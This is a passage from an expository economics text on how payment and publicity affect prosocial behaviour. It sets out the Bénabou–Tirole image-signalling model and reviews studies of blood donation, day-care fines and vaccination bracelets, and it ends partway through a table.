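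The reversal comes at a payment of zero only when people have nothing profitable to do with their time. Someone who could earn $20 an hour and volunteers for an hour unpaid gives up $20, just as if the charity had charged her that amount. If it pays her $5, she still gives up $15, and turning up is still evidence that she isn't greedy. For her, the reversal comes at $20, when volunteering starts to be profitable. In the formulas, the payment minus the value of time replaces y.

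This change affects generosity too. Suppose that everyone in the first illustration (with μ_a = 36 and μ_y = 0) gives up time worth 5 for each unit of contribution. Supply is then only 7 without payment, rises to 40 when the payment reaches 5, and starts to fall when the payment passes about 6.2. Below 5, more pay makes the act better evidence of generosity, because it removes the suspicion that the people who turn up simply don't care about losing money. A voucher that covers a donor's lost earnings may therefore be safe even where a larger one would reduce donations.

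Laboratory subjects have already committed their time, so their tipping point is close to zero. For this reason, Bénabou and Tirole suspected that experiments had concentrated on the wrong range of payments. They recommended studying situations in which people's time is worth a substantial amount that varies from person to person.

### If generous people also like money

The formulas for ρ and χ assume that generosity and taste for money are unrelated. If they are positively correlated, a large contribution to a paid cause is weaker evidence of generosity, because the contributor probably likes the pay too. With θ = 0.2 and a payment of 2, ρ is 0.86 when the traits are unrelated and 0.71 when they are perfectly correlated. In the table's example, where nobody minds looking greedy, a correlation above about 0.42 would still make even the first small payment reduce supply.

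A negative correlation protects the image reward and can even raise it. Suppose the correlation is perfectly negative, again with θ = 0.2 and a payment of 2. Someone who is one point more generous than average then has a v_y 0.2 points below average, so the payment motivates her 0.4 points less and her direct motivation is only 0.6 points above average. Observers who understand this will give 1.67 points of credit for each point of direct motivation they detect. The payment makes her contribution more impressive because it appeals least to the most generous people.

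A charity can create some of this negative correlation by paying out of its own budget, since the donors who care most about its work then value the payment least. But the payment also attracts them less, so paying this way isn't necessarily better for the charity.

### What net crowding out requires

In their slides, Bénabou and Tirole say the key to the result is that people differ in more than one trait. If everyone valued money equally, θ would be zero and ρ would always be 1, so supply in the table's example would be 40 + 3y, which always rises with y. If instead everyone were equally generous, nobody could gain by looking generous, and only the fear of looking greedy could reduce supply.

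A payment reduces the image reward only if observers know, or at least suspect, that it exists. Suppose a sponsor secretly pays six per unit to people whom everyone believes to be volunteers. They keep the full image reward of 36 and contribute 4 + 18 + 36 = 58 on average, compared with 36.8 when the payment is public. In a July 2005 draft of the paper, Bénabou and Tirole analyse sponsors who keep their payments confidential, and assume that the audience forms a correct expectation of what the sponsor pays. If observers expect a payment of six, the image reward is 14.8 whatever the contributors actually receive. People who get nothing would then contribute only 18.8 on average. A false rumour of payment can therefore reduce contributions more than a real payment does, because contributors lose some of the image reward and receive no money.

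Even with two hidden traits and a public payment, supply rises with the reward at every level if people care too little about their image. When μ_y = 0 and the traits are unrelated, supply can fall only if μ_a exceeds the threshold given above, 1.54 × mean v_y/(kθ). This threshold is lower where people differ more in their taste for money, and higher where the average person values money more. A large enough μ_y or a positive correlation between the traits can take the place of a large μ_a. A reward can also discourage people through what they infer from the sponsor's decision to pay, but these results don't depend on that.

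### Handing the money back

A donor who thinks that the voucher would spoil her gift can hand the voucher back in front of her colleagues after donating. They then know that she didn't give blood for the voucher.

Letting donors refuse the reward cannot solve the problem if generosity is the only hidden trait. Every donor would lose the same amount by refusing a $4 voucher and gain the same esteem, so a generous donor would have no more reason to refuse it than anyone else. Refusal could work if taste for money is hidden as well, and these seem to be the same conditions that allow a reward to spoil a good deed. Someone who cares little about money loses less by refusing, so her refusal can show that she isn't greedy.

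Proposition 8 shows that the cure may fail if observers are also unsure how much each person cares about her image. In the earlier example of 20 keen, 30 moderate and 50 reluctant employees, giving blood is worth $10, $6 and $2 to them respectively and costs each of them $8. The voucher is worth $5 to half of each group and $3 to the other half. Within each of these subgroups, half the employees don't care about their image, and the other half will do whatever earns the best reputation.

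Employees who don't care about image never refuse the voucher, because refusing would cost them money and gain them nothing they want. Anyone who refuses must therefore want a good reputation. Image-driven employees give blood however generous they are, so colleagues have no reason to think a refuser better than the average employee, whose v is $4.80. The donors who keep the voucher include the 25 keen and moderate employees who don't care about image. If all the image-driven employees join them, the average v of donors who keep the voucher is $5.73, and their average taste for money is no higher than that of the whole workforce. Image-driven employees therefore look better if they keep the voucher, so nobody refuses it.

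This works much like the case of the boaster, and a dislike of vanity would again strengthen it. The argument is simple because it assumes that people care either only about image or not at all about it, but Bénabou and Tirole report that a weaker result holds without that assumption. As long as image concerns are finite, however strong, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody refuses the reward, and there may be others in which some people do. Even in the equilibrium that suits the sponsor best, some image-conscious people keep the reward.

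Some evidence suggests that audiences think as Proposition 8 requires. In the experiments in *Virtue Discounting*, people judged generous actors to be less virtuous when others could see what they did. But participants' ratings of principle and reputation-seeking as motives were only moderately negatively correlated (−0.46), so an actor could get some credit for principle even from people who thought she also wanted to be noticed. An audience like that might still think well of someone who refuses a reward.

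Some people give up money they have earned by doing good. In *Forgoing earned incentives to signal pure motives*, Kirgios, Chang and colleagues (2020) paid 763 people $2 each to write a letter to a child in hospital, then invited them to give back some or all of the money. Without further prompting, 27.1 percent did. The figure was 40.6 percent among those encouraged to see the joy and hope they had spread as their reward, and 29.0 percent among those encouraged to see the letter-writing practice they had gained as their reward. People therefore seem to have responded to the moral content of the reminder and not just to a second request.

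In a field experiment with 17,968 gym members, a similar reminder about healthy habits raised the share who donated their earnings by 1.04 percentage points. The effect was strongest among those who had exercised most, even though they had more earnings to give up. This fits the idea that refusing a reward is a signal, because people who had worked hardest had the most to gain from seeing their motives as pure. However, the donations went to the nonprofit that ran the programme, so some members may just have wanted to support it.

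These findings rule out any general claim that people never refuse rewards, but they don't contradict Proposition 8, which is only that people might not refuse them. The choices Kirgios and colleagues studied were also private, so the letter-writers had no colleagues watching who might suspect them of refusing the $2 for show.

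## What happens when good deeds are paid for

In the model, payment discourages people by changing what others think of them. At least three other explanations also predict that payment can reduce good deeds, so an experiment that finds this effect doesn't by itself show that image is the cause. People may take the offer as bad news about the task, as in Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model. Money may switch people from a social frame to a market one, so that they stop thinking of the act as a favour and ask whether the pay is worth the effort. Or payment may make people feel controlled, so that they enjoy the act less.

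Unlike these rival explanations, the image explanation requires an audience, though that audience can be oneself. The best test is therefore to vary pay and publicity separately and see whether pay works less well in public. Few studies do this, and the experiment that Bénabou and Tirole called "a striking match" for their predictions was not one of them.

### Blood donors in Gothenburg

The match came from Mellström and Johannesson's *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, published in 2008. The 2006 paper quotes a working version with 238 subjects. The final version has 262 subjects and almost identical percentages.

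New blood donors in Sweden must first pass a health examination. Mellström and Johannesson invited students at Gothenburg University who were not yet donors to take it, which required about half an hour, including a bus ride to the hospital. They randomly divided the students into three groups. They offered the first group no payment, the second SEK 50 (about $7), and the third a choice between keeping the SEK 50 and giving it to a children's cancer charity. The table shows the percentage of each group who agreed to take the examination.

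| | No payment | SEK 50 | SEK 50, to keep or give to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (153) | 52 | 30 | 53 |
| Men (109) | 29 | 37 | 33 |
| Everyone (262) | 43 | 33 | 44 |

If payment made no difference, a gap as large as the one between unpaid and paid women would turn up by chance about 2 times in 100. One as large as that in the whole sample would turn up nearly one time in five, so the experiment doesn't establish that payment puts off people in general. The support for Titmuss therefore comes from the 104 women. Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare men and women, and they say the sample was too small to do it well. When they allowed for the students' faculties, the evidence for a fall among women weakened somewhat (p = 0.062).

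If women care more than men about their image, as Bénabou and Tirole suppose, they should agree more often when unpaid and react worse to payment. Both happened, but nobody measured how much these students cared about their image. The results fit the model if one accepts the assumption, but this is weaker support than a prediction made in advance.

The charity option is more informative. Both paid groups were offered the same sum for the same examination, so if the offer had made people think worse of the examination, it should have discouraged both. The lost-autonomy explanation has a similar problem. As Mellström and Johannesson point out, anyone who receives SEK 50 can give it to charity afterwards, so an explicit option should hardly matter to someone if payment only reduces her own enjoyment of the deed. It could matter a lot to someone who wants to show that she didn't come for the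 money. The result is easier to reconcile with the market-frame explanation, because an offer that mentions children with cancer may feel less like a job.

Other students could also see what each person decided. The students sat apart and answered on paper, but those who declined left the room, while those who agreed stayed to fill in a health declaration and then took the bus together. Decisions were visible in all three groups, so the experiment can't show whether payment would have discouraged women if they had decided in private.

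Nobody in the plain-payment group refused the money, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's result that people may accept rewards even when they care about their image. In the group with the charity option, 29 of the 39 people who agreed gave the money away. Perhaps ticking a box that the organisers provide looks less like showing off than handing money back does.

Mellström and Johannesson also asked students to explain their decisions. No one who declined in the paid group mentioned the money. This is weak evidence against the image explanation, since people who care about looking generous are unlikely to write that they declined for fear of looking greedy.

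### Pay in public and in private

An experiment at Princeton University varied pay and publicity separately. Its 161 undergraduates had up to five minutes to press two keys in turn. Each pair of presses earned money for a charity, starting at one cent and falling as the total rose. Some students, chosen at random, also earned the same amount for themselves. Some worked in private, while others had to tell everyone in the room at the end which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised, and how much, if anything, they had earned for themselves.

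For students who worked for the American Red Cross, the average number of pairs pressed was as follows.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No pay | 517 | 900 |
| Pay | 737 | 814 |

Publicity raised effort by 383 pairs when the work was unpaid but by only 77 when it was paid. Pay raised effort by 220 pairs in private and lowered it by 86 in public, though the drop could be due to chance. The rival explanations are hard to reconcile with this pattern. If the offer of money had made the task seem unpleasant, turned a favour into a job or made students feel controlled, it should have done so in private too, where pay raised effort as ordinary economics predicts.

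Another 26 students, who could earn substantial bonuses for themselves, averaged 1,290 pairs, so the students in public had not reached the limit of how fast they could press.

The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it didn't show net crowding out, even though the conditions strongly favored it. The students had already given up their time, the pay was only a few dollars, and they had to announce it. The results show at most that pay stopped motivating the students in public.

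Some students worked for the National Rifle Association instead, which most Princeton students viewed negatively. When participants thought that other students disliked their charity, pay raised effort in private from 204 pairs to 559 and had no detectable effect in public. The overjustification effect doesn't predict this. If working for an unpopular cause makes someone look bad, pay gives her an excuse, so pay should raise effort more in public. A fear of looking greedy could explain the result, because someone who helps a cause she dislikes for a few dollars must want the money badly. But the evidence is thin, because among the students who actually worked for the association, the difference between public and private could easily be chance.

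The same researchers ran a version of the experiment in a gym at MIT, where 151 people cycled for up to ten minutes and raised $1 a mile for charity. Pay added about 0.56 miles in a private room and nothing on the main floor. This is weaker evidence than the Princeton result, because the organisers introduced pay only in the later weeks, and people who did not want to earn money in public could stay away.

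If people avoid paid good deeds because of what others might conclude, the problem should shrink when others already know what they are like. Christine Exley tested this in *Incentives for Prosocial Behavior* (2018). People with a history of volunteering responded less to image concerns when others knew about that history. They were less likely to volunteer, presumably because they had less to prove. In Exley's laboratory experiment, public payment was also much less likely to discourage them.

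The rival explanations don't explain why it should matter whether other people know someone's history. The result also implies either that a record of volunteering reassures observers about greed as well as generosity, or that volunteers don't much mind looking greedy. If observers knew only that a volunteer was generous, they could still attribute any extra effort under payment to greed, and more confidently than before.

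Volunteer firefighters, some of whom receive small stipends, provide similar evidence. In *Why Volunteer?*, Carpenter and Myers measured altruism with a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another. They measured concern for image with a survey and used records of emergency calls to measure time spent volunteering. Stipends increased volunteering, but less so among people who cared more about their image. This is the interaction the model predicts, found in real work that people do for years. However, the stipends were not assigned at random, so fire departments that pay may differ in other ways from those that don't.

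### Small payments and small fines

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini produced the results that economists most often associate with payment backfiring. *Pay Enough* (1998) studied pupils in Israel, who go from door to door on certain days of the year to collect for charity. Gneezy and Rustichini told 30 pairs of pupils how important the cause was and that the amount each pair collected would be made public. They told another 30 pairs the same thing and promised them 1 percent of what they collected. They promised a third set of 30 pairs 10 percent. In the version that Bénabou and Tirole discuss, the experimenters, not the charity, paid these rewards.

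The unpaid pairs collected NIS 239 on average, the pairs paid 1 percent of what they collected NIS 154, and the pairs paid 10 percent NIS 219. The difference between no pay and 1 percent is suggestive (p = 0.098). Much of it comes from pairs who collected nothing, who made up nine of the 30 pairs paid 1 percent but only three of the unpaid pairs. Among pairs who collected at least NIS 100, the three groups don't differ significantly.

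A pair paid 1 percent of what it collected would have earned NIS 2.40 to share if it had matched the average unpaid pair. Bénabou and Tirole's model can explain why such a small sum would reduce effort, since it changes the meaning of the act while adding almost nothing to its rewards. Gneezy and Rustichini prefer the market-frame explanation, in which the mention of money leads pupils to compare the pay with the effort, and the pay is absurdly low. Under both explanations, effort can recover at 10 percent because a large enough payment can make up for whatever motive it destroys. Since everyone expected the totals to become public, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

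In their other experiment, which involved no good deed, they gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question test and paid them a flat fee for turning up. Students who earned nothing extra averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those who earned NIS 0.10 for each correct answer averaged only 23.1, while those who earned NIS 1 averaged 34.7 and those who earned NIS 3 averaged 34.1. Again, many of the low scores came from people who barely tried.

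Gneezy and Rustichini briefly consider whether students cared what the experimenter thought of them. They dismiss this because students should care equally with and without pay. But in the 2006 model, what the experimenter concludes from a student's effort depends on whether the student is paid, so the same concern can have a different effect. A few students might have worked hard when unpaid to look conscientious, and held back when paid a little to avoid looking eager for small change. This explanation seems strained for a test that students took in silence, and a market frame explains the results more simply.

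Sponsors don't seem to anticipate the problem. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to choose whether the person they were matched with should get NIS 0.10 per correct answer or nothing. These students earned money for each correct answer their match gave and had to cover the NIS 0.10 themselves, yet 46 of them chose to pay it.

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. After four weeks, six of them began fining parents NIS 10 (about $2.70) for arriving more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explanation. The other four never introduced one. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

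| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The image explanation can account for the middle column, because a fine reduces both the credit for being punctual and the shame of being late. But in the 2006 model, credit for punctuality should return as soon as the fine is removed. Lateness should then have fallen back towards eight, but it stayed above 18.

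Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data can't show which is right. One is that parents learned from the small fine that the worst consequence of coming late was $2.70, and they still knew this after the centre dropped the fine. Before the fine, the contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. The other is that parents had felt they shouldn't exploit a teacher's kindness, until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. This second explanation requires another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for lateness staying high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that lateness may have led to more lateness, because one more late parent is little extra trouble for a teacher who is already waiting with other children.

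The information explanation resembles the idea that payment is bad news about a task, except that here the fine was good news for latecomers. This explanation fits the timing best, because lateness rose over three or four weeks, as if parents were testing how far they could go, and didn't fall when the fine ended.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, this time with records for each family. They also gave a sceptical outside economist, Ariel Rubinstein, the chance to call the managers and ask about the study. Lateness rose again with the fine and rose further after it ended. It increased most among the families who had been late most often before the fine.

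Fines can still reduce lateness. In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents for late pickups at its 32 municipal after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They point to three differences from Haifa. The town consulted parents before it introduced the fine. It justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, rather than by the cost of lateness. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort.

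Deschamps and Pénin had no comparison group, so something else may have reduced lateness that year. Lateness was also much rarer in Asnières from the start, at about 0.6 percent of pickups, compared with nearly 5 percent in Haifa. But the threat of exclusion fits the information explanation well. Parents in Haifa learned that nothing worse than a small fine would happen to them, while parents in Asnières learned that they could be excluded.

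In a later survey experiment, online respondents read a story about the day-care centre. They also said they were less willing to come late when the centre introduced a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when the fine ended. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gneezy and Rustichini's 53 sponsors show that people imagining a small incentive tend to expect it to work, whether or not it does.

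### Rewards for blood donors and for vaccination

The best evidence on rewards for giving blood comes from actual donations. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and also ran a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. The rewards did not raise the share of would-be donors whom the Red Cross turned away as ineligible, which counts against Titmuss's first claim, that payment lowers the quality of blood.

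A substantial part of the increase came from donors who left nearby drives that offered no reward, so a blood service that looked only at the drives with rewards would overestimate the gain. These donors were willing to give blood without a reward but switched to drives that offered one. They would not have switched if they had been very worried about looking greedy.

In a later review in *Science*, the same economists counted 19 rewards that researchers had studied, including gift cards and a day off work. According to Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*, 18 of them increased donations. The exception, a free cholesterol test, had no effect. None of the 15 rewards with safety data had a detectable effect on safety.

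A reward might still do harm later by teaching people to expect one. Lacetera and Macis looked for this effect in *Time for Blood* (2012), a study of a law that gives blood donors paid leave. Donors who stopped being eligible for the leave continued to donate more often than they had before they were eligible. If payment had permanently damaged their motivation, they should have donated less. The image model doesn't predict this result either, since a reward's effect on reputation should end with the reward. Perhaps the donors had formed a habit.

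Survey results are less encouraging. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* draws on answers from 26,192 people in 28 European countries, 38 percent of whom had given blood at some time. People in countries that offer donors financial rewards were less likely to have given. But Solow's objection to Titmuss applies here too, because countries short of volunteers have more reason to pay. According to the paper, people in surveys tend to deny that rewards attract them, while experiments and donation records more often show that they do. The paper attributes part of the remaining variation to differences in norms about accepting rewards.

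Payment has also increased vaccination. In a Swedish trial during the Covid-19 pandemic (Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2021), an offer of about $24 raised the vaccination rate from roughly 72 to 76 percent. Some critics had feared that, as in the bad-news explanation, payment would make people suspicious of the vaccine. Schneider and colleagues (2023) followed up the trial and found no harm to trust, perceived vaccine safety or uptake of later doses. The trial is weaker evidence about image, because few people see who gets vaccinated or know who was paid for it.

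### How often payment backfires

Net crowding out seems uncommon outside the laboratory. None of the 19 rewards for blood donors reduced donations, and stipends for firefighters and payments for vaccination increased the behaviour they were meant to encourage. The clearest exception is the Haifa fine, which is also the result the 2006 model explains least well. The results for the women in Gothenburg and the pupils offered 1 percent fit the model better, but both are statistically fragile.

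This count may make payment look safer than it is. Charities and blood services choose rewards they expect to work, and many avoid cash. If they have learned from experience which offers cause offence, researchers will rarely observe the harmful ones.

The model predicts that payment can backfire when other people can see both the act and the reward, people care a great deal about their image, and the reward makes a former sacrifice profitable. It doesn't predict that payment will usually backfire. Most rewards for blood donors probably don't make donating profitable, since a modest gift card is rarely worth as much as the donor's time. In Gothenburg, by contrast, the students had already come to the session, and SEK 50 may have been worth more to them than half an hour of their time.

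The pattern of successes and failures roughly matches the model's predictions. This is only moderate support, because a market frame also predicts that small payments do the most damage. Stronger support comes from the studies in which the effect of pay depended on the audience, on what the audience already knew, or on how much people cared about their image. These studies show that payment weakens the image motive, but not that it often weakens it enough to reduce the total.

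It is also hard to predict where the total should fall, because none of the field studies measured both people's concern for image and the spread in their taste for money. Most of them compared a single payment with no payment, which can't trace a supply curve that rises, falls and rises again. Mellström and Johannesson wanted to try a range of payments in Gothenburg, but that would have required a larger sample.

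## Visibility, praise and shame

In the Princeton experiment, having an audience increased unpaid participants' effort more than pay increased the effort of those working in private. Recognition also costs very little. Governments award medals, universities give honorary degrees, and charities send donors pictures of the child they sponsor. Public shaming is just as cheap. Bénabou and Tirole mention websites that name parents who owe child support, and local newspapers that print the licence plates of cars photographed in areas known for prostitution.

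The American judge Richard Posner argued in the late 1970s that people should have almost no legal right to conceal facts about themselves, because most of what they conceal reflects badly on them. In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) take up this challenge to defenders of privacy, asking why a society should not publicise everything people do that affects others if publicity makes them behave better at almost no cost.

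Publicity raises visibility, x, which multiplies both image weights in the utility function. If the act is unpaid and everyone cares equally about looking generous, doubling x doubles the image reward, with no upper limit. A limit appears once people differ in how much they care.

### When good deeds look like image-seeking

Suppose that people choose how many hours to volunteer without pay, and that the marginal cost of the a-th hour is a (so k = 1). They differ in their generosity, v_a, and also in γ_a, their taste for looking generous. Observers can see neither. Each person then volunteers

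a = v_a + xργ_a

hours. As before, ρ is the share of an unusually large contribution that observers credit to generosity, and xγ_a is her image weight. The product xρ is the image incentive, which is the number of extra hours that publicity draws from someone whose γ_a is 1.

Observers must now separate generosity from a wish to look generous. As with pay, they should divide the credit according to how much each trait makes hours vary. If v_a and γ_a both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, generosity adds 1 to the variance of hours, and the taste for looking generous adds (xρ)². Therefore

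ρ = 1/(1 + x²ρ²).

This is the simplest case of Proposition 4 in the 2006 paper. ρ appears on both sides because of the same circularity as in the blood drive. Suppose x = 10. If observers credited everything to generosity (ρ = 1), the image incentive would be 10, and they would be wrong because differences in vanity would far outweigh differences in generosity. If they credited almost nothing to generosity, they would also be wrong, because nobody would bother to show off and behavior would mostly reflect generosity. At ρ = 0.2, the image incentive is 2, so vanity contributes 4 units of variance and generosity contributes 1. Generosity's share is therefore one fifth, which equals ρ.

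| Visibility, x | Share credited to generosity, ρ | Image incentive, xρ | Image incentive if everyone had a γ_a of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 10 | 1,000 |

If p is the image incentive, the equation becomes p + p³ = x. For example, p is 2 when x is 10, since 2 + 8 = 10. When p is large, the cubed term dominates, so the incentive grows roughly as the cube root of visibility. A sponsor who wants to double the incentive must then make good deeds about eight times as visible.

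In this unpaid case, more publicity never reduces the image incentive. If it did, vanity would account for less of the variation in hours, observers would credit more of it to generosity, and the incentive would rise, which is a contradiction. But each extra unit of publicity adds less to the incentive than the one before. Suppose a charity gains $13 from each unit of image incentive and pays $1 for each unit of publicity. It should buy 10 units (x = 10), which gives an incentive of 2. If the price of publicity halves, it should buy about 27 units, but the incentive rises only to 2.9. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that parents, teachers and governments who rely on praise and shame will find them effective only up to a point.

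Heavy publicity also makes a list of top donors a weaker guide to generosity. When nobody is watching, the hours people give correspond exactly to their generosity. The correlation falls to about 0.45 at x = 10 and to 0.1 at x = 1,000, where the people at the top of the list are mostly those who care most about being on it.

The same reasoning changes what pay does in public. With unrelated traits and nobody afraid of looking greedy, a payment adds θ²y² to the bottom of the fraction:

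ρ = 1/(1 + θ²y² + x²ρ²)

A payment for which θy is 1 would halve the image incentive at any level of publicity if everyone had the same image weight. If image weights differ, the same payment cuts the incentive from 0.68 to 0.45 at x = 1, but only from 2.0 to 1.85 at x = 10 and from 4.6 to 4.5 at x = 100. When publicity is high, the audience already suspects everyone of showing off, so it gives little credit that payment could reduce. An experimenter testing whether payment reduces the image reward could therefore miss the effect by making the audience too large.

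These results depend on some convenient assumptions. Normal distributions imply that a few people want to look selfish, although a high enough average γ_a makes them rare. Bénabou and Tirole also look only for solutions in which reputation rises linearly with the contribution, and they can't rule out others. The exact cube root comes from the normal distributions and the quadratic cost, so it is best read as an illustration of how quickly publicity can lose its force.

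### What publicity hides from a planner

Even when publicity works, it can also make it harder to tell why people changed their behaviour. Suppose a town council publishes each household's water use during a drought, and residents cut back a great deal. The council must decide how much to spend on conservation. It should spend a lot if residents cut back because they think saving water matters, but less if they just feared their neighbours' disapproval.

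In a simple version of the model of Ali and Bénabou, the average cut is

mean v_a + q + xρm,

where q is the value that residents place on saving water and m is their average taste for looking good. The council knows the mean v_a but is unsure about q and m. Suppose its uncertainty about q has a standard deviation of 2 and its uncertainty about m has a standard deviation of 1. If residents then cut back more than it expected, it should attribute 94 percent of the surprise to q when the image incentive, xρ, is 0.5. It should attribute half of the surprise to q when the incentive is 2, and only 16 percent when it is 4.6.

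The council has this problem because it doesn't know how much the town as a whole cares about appearances. Ali and Bénabou think this is especially hard to predict because other people carry out the punishment, which may be a few cold looks or a mob. Differences between residents make it hard to judge any one household, but they average out over the town, so a council that knew m could subtract the effect of publicity and work out q exactly.

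If the council knew m, it could choose x so that the fear of disapproval exactly offset residents' temptation to leave the saving to others. If it doesn't know m, the same list will sometimes produce far too much effort and sometimes far too little, and a larger x makes both mistakes bigger. When the uncertainty about m is half as large as its expected value, Ali and Bénabou's formula puts the best level of publicity at 80 percent of what it would be without that uncertainty, even if the council learns m before it decides what to spend. If the council never learns m, the best level is lower still, because publicity then leads to mistakes in spending too. Similarly, publicising donors' names makes their donations weaker evidence that a cause deserves money, so a foundation that does this should match private donations less generously.

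The argument also applies to laws that follow public morals. Within a few decades, divorce and homosexuality went from deep stigma to broad acceptance in many countries. Lawmakers who infer people's values from their behaviour will be slow to notice such a change if everyone hides their new views for fear of the neighbours. The model therefore implies that norms and laws will adapt slowly in small villages and other places where people have little privacy, and that privacy should generally be greater in a fast-changing society than in a static one.

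Ali and Bénabou see problems with continuing to publish the list and using an anonymous survey to find out what residents really think. Surveys are expensive, and people may shade their answers to influence policy or may not admit to unpopular views. But residents have little reason to lie to a pollster about watering the lawn, and in the model a planner with good information of her own loses little by publicising conduct. The case for privacy is strongest where people would hide their views even from a pollster, as with sex, religion or politics.

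### Putting a number on the image reward

To choose x, a planner needs to estimate how much people care about being seen. One way to do this is to let people avoid being seen and observe how many do. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier sent fundraisers door to door and gave some households a flyer announcing the time of the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When it included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent, mainly because of fewer gifts under $10. The researchers estimated that saying no to a fundraiser in person costs people $3.80 if the charity is in their own state and $1.40 if it isn't.

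The same economists, with Gautam Rao, applied a similar method to elections in *Voting to Tell Others* (2017). People may vote partly because friends will ask whether they did, and they would dislike either admitting that they hadn't or lying about it. This motive was worth about $5 to $15 per person in the 2010 congressional election, depending on how much people dislike lying.

A second approach is to make an act more visible and see who changes their behaviour. For *Shaming Tax Delinquents* (2018), Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano sent letters to more than 34,000 people in three American states who owed a total of half a billion dollars in tax. Letters that made the debt more visible led more people who owed less than $2,500 to pay, but had no detectable effect on those who owed more. This may be because many people with large debts are unable to pay, rather than because they care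 less about shame.

*Social Signaling and Childhood Immunization* (Karing 2024) describes a 26-month experiment in 120 public clinics in Sierra Leone, where children need five vaccinations in their first year. Most communities in the study regarded parents who skip vaccinations as negligent, but parents thought that only 48 percent of other parents knew about their own child's vaccinations. In one group of clinics, children received a yellow bracelet at the first vaccination, and nurses exchanged it for a green one if the child had the first four on time. In a second group, children had to have all five on time to get the green bracelet. In a third, parents chose either colour at the start, so the colour did not show whether the child had received later vaccinations. A control group gave out no bracelets.

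A green bracelet for five vaccinations raised the share of children who had all five on time by 13.3 percentage points, from 57 percent in the control group. Compared with uninformative bracelets, the increase was still 10.5 points, so most of it can't be due to parents liking the bracelets or using them as reminders. A green bracelet for four vaccinations had almost no effect. Parents aiming for the five-vaccination bracelet were also more likely to have their children's first four vaccinations done on time, months before anyone could see that bracelet. At one year of age, 78 percent of their children had received all five vaccinations, on time or late, compared with 69 percent in the control group. The programme cost $24.70 for each additional fully immunised child, which compares well with programmes that give parents money or goods.

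Both green bracelets made vaccination more visible by about the same amount, so the difference between their effects must come from something other than visibility, x. Karing suggests two explanations. Parents may have thought the fifth vaccination, against measles, more important than the fourth. Or they may have learned more from success than from failure. A green bracelet clearly showed that a child had been to the clinic on time, but a yellow one revealed a missed vaccination only to someone who knew the child's age and when each vaccination was due. If so, few parents would have felt much shame at failing to earn the easier bracelet, while the harder one would still have brought real credit.

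A field experiment measures the whole image reward in the utility function, which is visibility times the taste for looking good times what the act reveals. The taste alone would be the useful number to apply in a new setting, but researchers can rarely isolate it. If Karing had tested only the four-vaccination bracelet, she might have concluded that parents in Sierra Leone hardly care what others think of them.

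Publicity also makes people's morals harder to measure. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues found that image concerns distort direct choices and price lists by different amounts. A researcher who uses one method in private and the other in public can therefore mistake the effect of switching methods for the effect of being watched on how generous people appear.

### What people would pay to be seen

Butera and colleagues measured the image reward more directly, by asking people to put a price on it. In their charity experiments, participants scored points that turned into donations. Before starting, they answered 18 questions about how much they would pay, or would have to be paid, for others to see their score if it fell within a given range. Their answers helped determine whether the score was revealed. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, checked the results for three groups: 968 people online,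 384 in a laboratory at Berkeley and 118 in classes at Boston University. The dollar values in the table come from the curves fitted to participants' answers.

| | Online | Berkeley | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in private | 808 | 990 | 816 |
| Rise in score with public recognition | 104 | 135 | 116 |
| Value of having others see a score of zero | −$0.73 | −$3.33 | −$5.08 |
| Score at which being seen is worth nothing | about 540 | about 980 | about 1,480 |
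| Value of being seen at the average public score | +$0.38 | +$0.42 | −$2.00 |

Recognition raised scores by 13 or 14 percent in all three groups, although the groups valued it very differently. Near the average, having others see another hundred points was worth about 10 cents to the online participants and 30 to 35 cents to the students. This mismatch may have arisen because the students found extra points harder to earn, or because the online participants thought less carefully about prices.

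Fries also found large differences between people within each group, which is the condition under which publicity should lose its force. Evidence on how quickly this happens comes from the online participants, who were in groups of different sizes. Recognition raised scores by about 103 points in groups of 15 and 104 in groups of 300, so among strangers online, a small audience may have as much effect as one of a few hundred. If visibility were proportional to audience size, even the cube-root rule would make the image incentive at least 2.7 times as strong in the larger groups. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference, but one that large would have shown up.

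### Who gains from an audience

In the linear model, esteem is zero-sum, so even if publicity makes people work harder for esteem, it can't make them better off as a group by giving them more of it.

The unpaid blood drive shows who is worse off when others can see who gives. When the queue was hidden, only the 20 keen employees gave. When it was in the lobby, the 30 moderate employees gave too. The table compares how well off each employee is in the two cases, counting the value of giving, its cost and the esteem gained or lost.

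| | Queue hidden | Queue in the lobby | Change for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
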